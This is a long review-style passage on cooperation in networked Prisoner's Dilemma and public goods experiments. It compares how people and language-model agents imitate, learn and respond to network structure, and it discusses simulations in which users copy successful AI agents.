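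If people follow this rule and ignore their neighbours' earnings, the shape of the network should not affect how much they cooperate. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) presents simulations in which a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators reached the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test that prediction, and the results matched it.

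### How much do people copy success?

Traulsen and colleagues found that 62% of early choices matched unconditional imitation, leaving 38% unexplained. Some of those matches are coincidence, because with only two actions available, someone who chooses at random will match the rule half the time. In Traulsen and colleagues' simulation, which allows for this, players at first choose at random 76% of the time and copy the top earner 24% of the time, so 38 of the 62 percentage points are coincidence. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate imitation when they attribute the full 62% to it. The unexplained share fell by about 4% per round, so by the end of the game the simulated players still chose at random about 30% of the time.

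Some of the unexplained choices cannot be copying of any kind. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, but in only 45 recorded situations. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 situations. Traulsen and colleagues treat these moves as random exploration. Grujić and colleagues suggest that at least some are deliberate, because a player may want to exploit cooperative neighbours or restart cooperation. Conformity does not fit well either, because players cooperated less than half the time even when all four neighbours had cooperated.

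Exploration on this scale breaks up clusters, which would explain why fixed neighbours made no difference. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment, attributes the lack of cooperation to exploration over the short time a laboratory allows. The later Spanish experiments lasted about twice as many rounds, and cooperation did not recover.

Grujić and colleagues also used their reshuffling test on imitation. More than 70% of choices in their 2010 experiment matched the top earner's action, but the share was about as high when they placed the players at random. In the questionnaires afterwards, nobody said they had copied the best neighbour. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) applied the test to Traulsen and colleagues' data. About 75% of choices matched, mainly because the top earner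 was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected seemed to be imitating. This time the match was slightly better than chance, by a statistically significant margin.

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted a version of the Fermi rule, in which a player compares payoffs with the best-earning neighbour who took the other action. Players were more likely to switch when that neighbour was further ahead, and defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators. Because the fitted selection strength was high, they warn that results derived for weak selection may not always apply. However, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest payoff difference in a player's neighbourhood did not predict the player's next action.

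Such correlations are hard to interpret because payoffs depend on actions. A cooperator among defectors earns little and sees the defectors earning more, so they may switch to defection because of the defectors' behaviour or earnings. Experimenters have to change what players can see to separate these explanations.

Kirchkamp and Nagel showed some players each neighbour's payoff, and others only the average payoffs of the cooperators and of the defectors around them. The two groups played no differently. But players in both groups could see which action was earning more, so both could have copied the more successful action.

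Grujić and Lenaerts hid neighbours' payoffs from some of their players. They ran nine sessions of 50 rounds, each with 16 people on a four-by-four grid. The 80 people in five sessions saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, while the 64 in the other four saw only the actions. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 6 and cooperating with a defector 0. Cooperation started near 50% in both conditions and fell to around 30% after about ten rounds. The distribution of cooperation across players did not differ significantly between the conditions, although players who saw payoffs cooperated somewhat less in a regression on individual choices.

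The difference was clearer in how people switched actions. In the regression, the estimated chance of switching was about 29% under both conditions when there was no payoff gap. When a neighbour had earned 10 points more, it rose to about 44% for players who could see the gap and to 35% for those who could not. The increase among players who could not see the gap cannot be a response to displayed earnings, so part of the link between payoff gaps and switching in other experiments may not be imitation either.

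This is good evidence that visible earnings influence people, and it contradicts the stronger claim that people ignore payoffs. It doesn't prove that people copy their most successful neighbour because, as Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge, seeing someone else earn more may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. The influence didn't increase cooperation, because the successful neighbours were mostly defectors.

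### Learning from one's own earnings

Reinforcement learning can produce moody conditional cooperation even though the learner looks only at its own payoffs. Suppose a player with four neighbours receives the Spanish experiments' payoffs and expects 3 per neighbour. The player starts with a 50% chance of cooperating and has a learning rate of 0.5. After defecting, the player applies the learning formula to the chance of defecting again. The chance of cooperating in the next round is then:

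| Neighbours who cooperated | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 52% | 43% |
| 4 | 64% | 25% |

A cooperator with cooperative neighbours earns more than it expected and keeps cooperating, while a defector with the same neighbours earns even more and keeps defecting. The second column is too high when few neighbours cooperate, because the example gives everyone the same starting probability. In an experiment, people who have just defected tend to be those who cooperate less anyway.

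Cimini and Sánchez tested this explanation in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014). They started with agents that were already moody conditional cooperators and let the strength of their responses change under various update rules. Only reinforcement learning produced stable moody behaviour that resembled the human data. Horita and colleagues later found that learning models and a direct model of moody conditional cooperation were about equally accurate in describing people's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In their data, a player's last action changed the overall chance of cooperating but not the response to the neighbours, which differs from the pattern in the Spanish experiments.

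Games with changing neighbours should help to distinguish learning from reciprocity. A learner reacts to a good payoff whoever provided it, while someone who reciprocates has no reason to reward new neighbours for what the old ones did. In the 2010 Spanish experiment, the moody pattern disappeared when neighbours changed. Conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to do so again when more neighbours had cooperated, and Grujić and colleagues concluded that the behaviour comes from direct reciprocity. But the 2012 reanalysis of Traulsen and colleagues' data found the same moody pattern with fixed and changing neighbours, as expected if players were learning. The Spanish players had already spent 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, which may explain why the results differ.

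A third explanation combines selfishness with a tendency to conform to a norm. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits such a model to the data from the 1,229 pupils. Because several models can fit the same decisions, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

### Fixed networks that did sustain cooperation

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) argued that earlier experiments had failed to find network reciprocity because they used the wrong payoffs. Most had not met the condition b/c > k.

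In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played on small rings, with about eight people per session, two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation held steady when neighbours were fixed and declined when players changed position every round. In the second half of the game, cooperation was significantly higher with fixed neighbours.

A second experiment recruited 1,163 people online, with about 24 per session. Rand and colleagues tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6, running four sessions of 15 rounds for each. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, taken together, cooperation was stable in the second half of the game. In the other six, it kept falling. Cooperation was no better when b/c equalled k than when b/c was lower, and the effect of b/c exceeding k remained after they controlled for b/c itself. They also ran the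 three favourable combinations with changing neighbours, and cooperation declined.

The players' positions also fit the theory. Cooperators clustered only when b/c exceeded k, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in the other sessions but not in these.

For games other than the donation game, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

The Spanish payoffs give 17/3, or about 5.7, which is too low for the eight neighbours in the 2010 experiment but high enough for the four in the 2012 grid, where cooperation fell anyway. Rand and colleagues object that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once.

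Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs with this condition in mind. Each player had four neighbours and b/c was 5, and they expected between 45% and 60% cooperation. They observed 30% to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They suggested that the condition may need revising.

Group size may explain part of the discrepancy, because in small populations b/c has to exceed k by a wider margin. The finite-population formula for the death-birth rule gives these thresholds:

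| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Threshold | Did cooperation hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | no |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | no |
| Rand and colleagues, students | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | yes |
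| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | yes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | no |

With only 16 people, Grujić and Lenaerts' payoffs were below the threshold. The 2012 grid is the only exception in the table, but an important one because it had by far the most players. It also lasted 51 rounds, whereas the evidence for stability online comes from the second half of a 15-round game. The students' game was as long as the Spanish one but used much smaller networks.

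The threshold comes from a model that assumes people copy success, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Rand and colleagues' results might therefore have another cause, such as reciprocity, which may also work better when the benefit is large and players have few neighbours. A large benefit makes mutual cooperation more worthwhile, and with only two neighbours, each one has more influence on what a player experiences. The results do rule out the claim that fixed networks never help people cooperate.

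People cooperate more reliably when they can choose their partners. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often but failed when they could do so only rarely. Players with frequent chances to change links dropped defectors and linked to cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

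### The mixed model against the human data

Vilone and colleagues compared their mixture of blind copying and unconditional imitation with these experiments. They set q at 0.3 because at most about 70% of choices in the data looked like copying the best neighbour. They simulated 3,000 agents on a random network and a scale-free network, with T = 1.4 and P = S = 0, close to the Spanish payoffs.

While the population was still changing, its agents behaved much like moody conditional cooperators. If an agent had just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again rose almost linearly with the share of its neighbours who cooperated. If it had just defected, its chance of cooperating was low and depended little on its neighbours. The network did not affect this pattern.

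The mixture can produce this pattern without moods. A defector surrounded by cooperators usually earns more than they do, so under unconditional imitation it keeps defecting. It can return to cooperation only by copying blindly, which happens at most 30% of the time. A cooperator in a cooperative neighbourhood has few defectors to copy, and its highest-earning neighbour is often another cooperator.

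But with these payoffs the simulated population eventually reaches full cooperation. In the two Spanish experiments, cooperation began above 50% and fell to between 20% and 30%. Vilone and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and add that if people were moving towards unanimity at all, they were moving slowly and probably towards defection. They describe their mixture as a sufficient but not necessary explanation of moody conditional cooperation, and mention learning as an alternative.

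The experiments don't establish the value of q either. The moody pattern appeared in the simulations for a wide range of values, so it can't show how often people copy blindly. The 70% figure also can't show this, because Grujić and colleagues found about the same share of apparent imitation after placing the players at random.

The mixed model also leaves out the exploration that Traulsen and colleagues observed. In the model, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators never defects, whereas people in that position defected 28% of the time. If the model included such defections, the simulated population could not stay at full cooperation.

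## Experiments with language-model agents on networks

An LLM agent reads a description of the game and of what its neighbours did, then replies with an action. It has no built-in update rule, so researchers have to infer from its choices whether it copies anyone, as they do with people. But because they write everything the agent reads, they know exactly which actions and payoffs it could have responded to.

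### The 2012 experiment with models as players

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, replaced the 1,229 pupils in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment with language models. They kept the two networks, the number of rounds, and the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0. In the prompt, they told each agent to maximise its own earnings and called the two actions "green" and "brown", to make the model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, an agent saw its own action and payoff and those of every neighbour. As in the original, the display scaled each neighbour's payoff to the agent's own number of neighbours.

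On the grid, nine open-weight models showed very different levels of cooperation, with Qwen3 32B cooperating most. Two were Llama models with altered alignment, which also behaved differently from the unaltered versions. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used Llama 4 for the main simulations because its average on the grid was closest to the pupils' average. The rough match in the first row of the table is therefore partly a result of that choice.

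| Network | Neighbours | Pupils' cooperation | Agents' cooperation | Response error after cooperating | Response error after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Irregular | fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| Grid | changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) | 34.1 | 4.6 |
| Irregular | changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) | 21.7 | 10.7 |

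The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across individuals, in percentage points. The response error is the typical difference, also in percentage points, between the agents' and the pupils' chance of cooperating when the same share of their neighbours had just cooperated.

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the pupils. On the fixed networks, the correlation between the agents' cooperation rate and the pupils' was about 0.6. For changes in the rate from one round to the next, the correlation was 0.28 on the grid and 0.15 on the irregular network.

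Network shape made little difference, with 29% cooperation on the fixed grid and 31% on the fixed irregular network. Fixed neighbours didn't reliably increase cooperation either. Cooperation was 5 points higher with fixed neighbours than with changing ones on the grid, but 5 points lower on the irregular network. This agrees with the human result, but it doesn't show that the agents ignored earnings, because the scaled display again kept hubs from standing out.

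The agents on the grid varied much less than the pupils in how often they cooperated. If 625 identical agents each cooperated at random 29.1% of the time for 51 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, and the simulation gave 6.9. The pupils' standard deviation was 17.0, two and a half times what chance would produce. The agents were probably so similar because they all ran the same model with nearly the same prompt, which described only the previous round, so lasting differences could come only from an agent's position. That would also explain the wider spread on the fixed irregular network, where the number of neighbours varied. Personas, such as telling the agents that they were high-school students, made little difference to the results, and neither did varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

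Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also report how often players repeated their last action, which was 64.0% of the time for pupils on the fixed grid and 57.9% for agents. Because switches in the two directions nearly balance over a long game, these figures imply the following chances of cooperating:

| Fixed neighbours | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, grid | 51% | 28% |
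| Agents, grid | 28% | 30% |
| Pupils, irregular network | 53% | 32% |
| Agents, irregular network | 37% | 29% |

The pupils' choices depended strongly on their own last action. This dependence was absent among the agents on the grid and much weaker among those on the irregular network. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours, which the averages do not show. Their response was steeper than the pupils' in most conditions, but on the fixed grid, the response after defecting sloped in the opposite direction.

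Replacing some of the agents with players that chose at random brought the population's behaviour closer to the pupils'. With 20% random players on the grid, the error after cooperating fell from 39.7 to 25.5 points. It kept falling as the share rose, reaching 6.0 points at 60%, where the overall cooperation curve also fitted better than with no random players. This mainly shows how poorly the agents imitated people who had just cooperated, since a coin flip comes close to the pupils' rate of 51%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues don't offer the random players as a correction.

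Blind copying does not describe these agents, because it would make cooperation rise linearly with the share of cooperating neighbours, and their responses were not consistently linear or even increasing. The analysis does not show whether they tended to copy the top earner, because it relates their choices to neighbours' actions, not payoffs. The prompt also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note substantially affected behaviour. Cooperation levels may therefore differ among agents that know they are dealing with other agents.

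### Copying on a search task

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, measured copying directly, though not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They adapted a task that Mason and Watts had given to groups of 16 people in 2012. Players search a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. Each cell is worth between 0 and 100 points, and only one is worth 100. Each player has three neighbours and sees all of those neighbours' earlier guesses and payoffs. One player's success doesn't lower the others' payoffs, and a good cell is worth the same to whoever finds it. Copying success is therefore safer here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector's earnings depend on having cooperators around it.

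The language model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. He and colleagues compared it with two Bayesian search programs, which use every payoff they have seen to estimate the value of the other cells and pick the most promising one. Each kind of player completed 480 games, covering 60 landscapes on eight networks. The human figures come from the 2012 sessions, which used different landscapes, so the humans' behaviour can be compared but not their scores.

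| Players | Copying rate | Correlation between copying and payoff | Average payoff in the last round | Games in which someone found at least 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| LLM, random first guess | 86% | 0.42 | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | not comparable | not comparable |

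The ranges for payoffs and discoveries cover three levels of difficulty. The language-model agents that copied more received only slightly higher payoffs. He and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly imitated their neighbours' positions, whether or not those positions had high payoffs.

The copying rate alone can't support that conclusion. A guess counts as copying if it lands within three cells of any neighbour's previous guess, whatever the reason. The Bayesian programs have no rule for imitation, yet their copying rate is about 75%, because they and their neighbours infer the same good location from the same payoffs. Once a group has gathered in one place, even an agent that repeats its own guess counts as copying. By the last round, the language-model agents were on average two or three cells apart, compared with ten for people.

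The correlations are better evidence, but they compare how much each agent copied with how much it earned, and don't show whom it copied. Suppose all 16 agents settle on a hill worth 70 points because none has found the one worth 100. Each could have copied its best-earning neighbour every time, and the data would still show heavy copying with mediocre payoffs. A more direct test would check whether an agent moves towards its best-earning neighbour more often than towards the other two.

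### When every agent makes the same first guess

With the default prompt, 7,677 of the 7,680 first guesses were the exact centre of the grid. The sixteen agents therefore learned the value of only one cell in the first round, and their neighbours' results added no information. The identical guesses also inflate the copying rate, because an agent that stays near the centre in the second round counts as copying all three neighbours.

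He and colleagues added one sentence to the first-round prompt, telling the agent to pick its first guess at random from the whole grid. The average payoff over the game rose by 9.4 points. The number of steps between agents made no detectable difference with the default prompt, but with random first guesses, groups did better when there were fewer steps, as people had in 2012. Going from the most compact network to the most stretched-out one lowered the average payoff by about 2.3 points, roughly a quarter of the gain from the extra sentence.

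The agents may have made the same guess because they failed to consider where the others would start, or because they favour midpoints. He and colleagues leave this open. Either way, copying can only spread a discovery that some agent has already made.

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, found a related problem when agents could decide whether to observe others. Ten agents chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs for 100 rounds. Before each choice, an agent could look at one other agent's last option and payoff, but thinking about whom to watch used some of the limited text it could generate that round. In 93% of comparable cases, agents using gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the search task, copied an option with a higher average payoff than the best one they had found alone. Yet these populations earned 21% less in total than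 those whose agents couldn't observe one another. They settled on a few options early and stopped trying the rest. For two other models, being able to observe others changed the total by less than 5%.

The 93% figure shows that the agents copied good options, but not that they looked for good options to copy. If most of the others had already found something better, copying one at random would usually have helped. A simple algorithm benefited from watching others in the same setting, so the displayed payoffs did contain useful information.

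In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised their own instructions and could adopt one another's. The larger gpt-oss-120b looked at others in 36% of rounds and GLM-5.3-Flash in only 8%. By the end, the five sets of instructions in a gpt-oss group traced back to an average of one early revision, compared with nearly five when the agents worked alone. Groups of neither model clearly outperformed solo agents that used the same amount of computation.

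### Showing actions without payoffs

In these search tasks, an agent could respond to a neighbour's action, its payoff or both. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) showed agents their neighbours' actions but not their payoffs. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, played six games for 20 rounds. All ten played in the same game, so the network determined only who could observe whom. A link from one agent to another let the first see the second's past actions. An agent with no links knew only its own history and a summary of the group's last result, such as the total in a shared pool.

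Ilami and Heydari describe copying with a linear model:

next action = (1 − η − κ) × own last action + κ × average last action of the agents observed + η × target

Here κ is the strength of imitation, and η is the strength of the pull towards a target that depends on the game and its feedback. Suppose an agent contributed 12 tokens to a shared pool, the agents it observes contributed 4 on average, and the target is 10. With κ = 0.4 and η = 0.1, its next contribution is 0.5 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.6. If it observes nobody, κ drops out and the result is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.8. The imitation term works like blind copying on average, since it doesn't depend on what the observed agents earned.

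The experiments used from zero to all 90 possible links, placed at random, with 12 runs at each level. Welfare is the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. In the guessing game, it is the negative of the distance from the target.

| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with all links | Rank correlation between links and welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option whose value is the same for all | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
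| Guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden total | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt in which all ten must cooperate | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06, not significant |
| Public goods game | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Public goods game that pays only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Going to a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

The public goods game is the closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent has 20 tokens per round and can contribute any number of them. Each contributed token returns half a token to the contributor and five to the group as a whole. The welfare figures correspond to an average contribution of about 13 tokens with no links and about 6 with every possible link. Because Ilami and Heydari placed the links at random and kept the rest of the prompt the same, the drop is good evidence that seeing other agents' actions caused this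 model to contribute less.

Adding links didn't always reduce welfare. In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and then dropped to its lowest level with 90. The pattern that observation helps when individual and group interests agree and hurts when they conflict is based on six games. Its p-value of 0.05 is the lowest possible when comparing three games with three. Ilami and Heydari had also adjusted the payoffs in trial runs until information could change the outcome.

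They then checked whether agents followed those they observed. In the public goods game, an agent's next contribution was 0.38 tokens higher for each additional token the observed agents had contributed on average, after allowing for its own last contribution. Contributions by agents it couldn't observe had almost no effect. The response was positive in five of the six games and strongest in the stag hunt, at 0.66. It was negative in the bar game, which rewards being in the minority, so agents there tended to avoid what the observed agents had just done. This rules out blind copying as a fixed habit.

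Imitation of this kind cannot by itself explain why contributions fell. If two agents that contribute 12 and 4 tokens each move a quarter of the way towards the other, they end up at 10 and 6, and the average is still 8. Imitation also has no effect on the average in the linear model when every agent is observed by the same number of others. The average then depends on the target and η, but not on κ. With all 90 links, each agent observes the other nine, so the model predicts the same average contribution as with no links. Something in the agents' behaviour must therefore have given low contributions more influence than high ones.

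Agents may work out the missing payoffs. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so an agent that contributes 4 tokens earns 8 more than one that contributes 12. An agent that knows the rules and sees the actions can infer who did best, and copying low contributors would then be success-based. Agents may also be reciprocating, cutting their contributions to avoid giving more than others but seldom raising them to match. Ilami and Heydari's regression would give a positive response in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

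### Why clusters failed to protect cooperation

With 40 observation links, welfare also depended on how the links were arranged. Ilami and Heydari compared a network with hubs, one with equal numbers of links per agent, a well-mixed one, and a "barbell" of two tight clusters joined by a bridge. In the public goods game, welfare was 8,870 with hubs and 6,189 with the barbell, or about 12 tokens per agent compared with 7. The barbell did worst in all three games in which individual and group interests conflict, with welfare 13% to 33% lower than under the best arrangement. In the other three games, the arrangement made little difference.

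Ilami and Heydari present this as a reversal of network reciprocity. They suggest that the agents in each cluster settled into their own bad pattern of play, and that the single bridge let in too little outside influence to correct it. The barbell differs from the other networks in several ways, so they don't attribute the loss to any one feature.

However, the usual mechanism could not operate here. It requires cooperators to receive most of their benefits from other cooperators, but all ten agents in this public goods game shared one pool, so a cluster of generous agents gave as much to the other cluster as to itself. Agents also couldn't see one another's earnings, and Cimini and Sánchez found that networks generally stop helping cooperation when agents don't use their neighbours' payoffs. The result shows that clustered observation is risky when everyone shares the same pool, but the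 experiment didn't test what happens when agents both play with and observe only their neighbours.

### Personality prompts and hubs

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma only with their neighbours and prompted each agent with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In games between two agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the personality prompts raised average cooperation from 7% to 49%. Agents with "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 22% for "thinking" types.

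On a scale-free network of 50 agents, Qiu then fixed the personality of the five with the most neighbours. Both sides cooperated on 67.5% of links when these hubs had a sociable, harmony-seeking type and on 28% when they had a commanding, goal-driven one. With random personalities the figure was 43.8%. Part of this effect is direct, because the hubs play a large share of the games. The experiment doesn't measure how much other agents copied them.

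Qiu also reports more cooperation on a regular network than on networks with random shortcuts, and attributes this to clusters. But the "regular" network was the least clustered of the four, with a clustering coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the network with few shortcuts. The two kinds of network ranked in the same order in three repetitions, but results varied more between repetitions on the same kind of network than between kinds.

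Each prompt included the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round and the action most of them had chosen. When Qiu removed this information, the share of links with mutual cooperation fell from 37–48%, depending on the network, to 23–25%. Seeing others' behaviour therefore supported cooperation in this experiment, but undermined it in Ilami and Heydari's public goods game.

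The experiments used different models, games and prompts, and one showed behaviour as individual actions while the other summarised the neighbourhood. Any of these differences could account for the opposite results. Agents weren't simply following a cooperative majority in one experiment and a selfish one in the other. Ilami and Heydari's agents contributed almost two-thirds of their tokens when they had no links, so there was plenty of generosity to copy.

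### Copying or payoff?

The evidence that agents respond to what others do is strong. In Ilami and Heydari's regression, agents' choices in every game depended on the agents they could observe, even though the prompt contained no one else's payoff. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports a similar result from naming games, in which agents try to settle on a common name and no name is better than another. The models tended to use the name that was most common in their memory, and larger models did so more strongly. This is conformity, but following the majority is also the sensible way to reach agreement in such a game, so the result doesn't show that a model would follow the majority if doing so lowered its own payoff.

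It is less clear how much agents respond to other agents' payoffs, because no experiment has isolated this effect. Llama 4 and gpt-oss-120b always saw actions and payoffs together, while Qwen2.5 saw only actions. Grujić and Lenaerts tested the effect in people by hiding payoffs, and the test could be more exact with language models. A researcher could run the same prompt many times, changing only a neighbour's payoff, and count how often the agent's choice changes.

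The studies also do not provide a value for q, the probability of blind copying in Vilone and colleagues' mixture. The 77% from the search task includes every guess that happened to land near a neighbour's. The 36% from Jha and colleagues' second experiment counts decisions to look at another agent's instructions, which the agents were free to ignore. Both figures come from the same model, so even one model's amount of copying depends on the task and on how researchers define copying.

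One model's results are also a poor predictor of another's. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested whether twelve models reproduce the decline in cooperation typical of people. Three did so in a repeated dilemma and one did so in a public goods game, where seven ended up contributing more than at the start. A simple program that based its contributions on what others contributed did reproduce the human decline in the public goods game, going from 48% of its tokens to 7%. Qiu's results vary as much between models. On the regular network, both sides cooperated on 48% of links with Llama, 14% with Gemma and 6% with a very small Qwen model.

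Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. In the search task, adding one sentence to the prompt made more difference than the choice among eight networks, and personality descriptions raised cooperation between pairs of Llama agents sevenfold. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for systematic checks of such effects. Its case study keeps the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma fixed while varying the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the history agents receive.

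For the mixed models, this means neither q nor the payoff-based rule can be treated as a fixed property of LLM agents, because a deployer who rewrites a prompt may change both. In the game experiments, each agent kept its model and instructions however badly it did. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) instead lets users adopt the models and instructions of more successful users, which reintroduces success-based copying among the people who choose the agents.

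## Simulations in which users copy the AI agents that earn most

An AI agent can spread or disappear even if its instructions never change, because the people who deploy agents can copy one another. Someone whose assistant does badly may ask a colleague which model they use and how they instruct it. The user then compares and copies, while the agent only plays the game.

Nearly all simulations of AI agent populations assume that users copy those who earn more. Most of the simulated populations are well mixed, meaning that any agent can play any other and any user can copy any other. The well-mixed simulations test success-based copying, but not the effect of a network.

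### One generation, step by step

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates 512 users. Each has a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, Collective or Selfish, which goes into the model's instructions. Before the simulation, each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game, first in plain language and then as a program. These programs, not the models, choose the moves during play. A program can react to how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones.

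Each generation has four steps:

1. **Play.** The simulation forms random groups, of 4 or of 64 depending on the experiment, until every user has played four games of 20 rounds. It then converts each user's earnings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the least and 1 the most that a single player could earn.
2. **Copying.** Each user looks at one random other user and adopts that user's model and attitude with the Fermi probability, at a selection strength of 1.
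3. **Mutation.** The model and the attitude each have a 0.25% chance of changing at random.
4. **Fresh strategy.** Any user whose model or attitude has changed draws a new program at random from the matching set.

Users only mildly favor higher earners when copying. Earnings on this scale differ by at most 1, so a user copies even the best possible earner at most 73% of the time. Gaps are typically smaller. For example, if two users play in the same groups of 64, and one always contributes to a shared pool while the other never does, their earnings differ by 0.34. When one looks at the other, the contributor copies the free-rider 58% of the time, and the free-rider copies the contributor 42% of the time. These small differences add up over the 2,000 generations of a run.

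Because of the fourth step, users copy a peer's model and attitude but not the peer's program. The study assumes that even the peer usually doesn't know exactly what their assistant is doing. One unusually good program therefore can't spread by itself, and a combination of model and attitude spreads only if its programs do well on average.

### Results by group size

The users played three games. In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit per round or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the group, so from their own contribution a player gets back half a unit in a group of 4 and 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the threshold game, contributing costs one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half of the group contributes. In the resource game, players harvest a regrowing stock either with restraint or intensively.

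Welfare efficiency measures where a group's total payoff falls between the lowest possible (0%) and the highest possible (100%). In the public goods game, it equals the share of moves that are contributions. The figures are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with the Collective attitude | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
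| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Threshold | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Threshold | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Resource | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Resource | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

The 23% efficiency in the threshold game is no better than if nobody contributed. In a group of 64, efficiency with no contributors is 24% rather than 0%, because the worst outcome is for 31 players to contribute and just miss the threshold.

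A Selfish instruction can lead to a good outcome. Gemini's Selfish programs start out cooperating more often than other models' Selfish programs, and in small groups they manage the shared resource well. With the selection strength raised to 4, 87% of users in the resource game with groups of 4 ended up with Gemini and the Selfish attitude. Welfare efficiency was 94%, even though only 12% of users had the Collective attitude.

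In the public goods game, stronger selection reduced welfare:

| Selection strength | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71% | 19% |
| 1 | 65% | 4% |
| 4 | 49% | 1% |

According to the earlier first-order calculation for pairwise comparison, cutting the selection strength from 1 to 0.25 weakens selection as much as having users copy blindly in 60% of updates. Users in this game would therefore be better off as a group if they gave less weight to one another's earnings. Random changes of attitude also have more influence when selection is weak, and they push the population towards an even split.

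### Why small groups help

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* attributes the difference to group selection. If half of all users have the Collective attitude, one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of such users, while a group of 64 almost never does. An all-Collective group earns more than other groups, so users are more likely to copy its members.

That explanation is incomplete because it works only if the programs react to one another. Suppose instead that some users always contributed and others never did. Both kinds would meet the same random mix of partners, so in groups of n, contributors would earn on average 1 − 2/n less per round than non-contributors, whatever the mix. In groups of 4 the disadvantage is 0.5 per round, which is smaller than in groups of 64, but contributors would still become less common.

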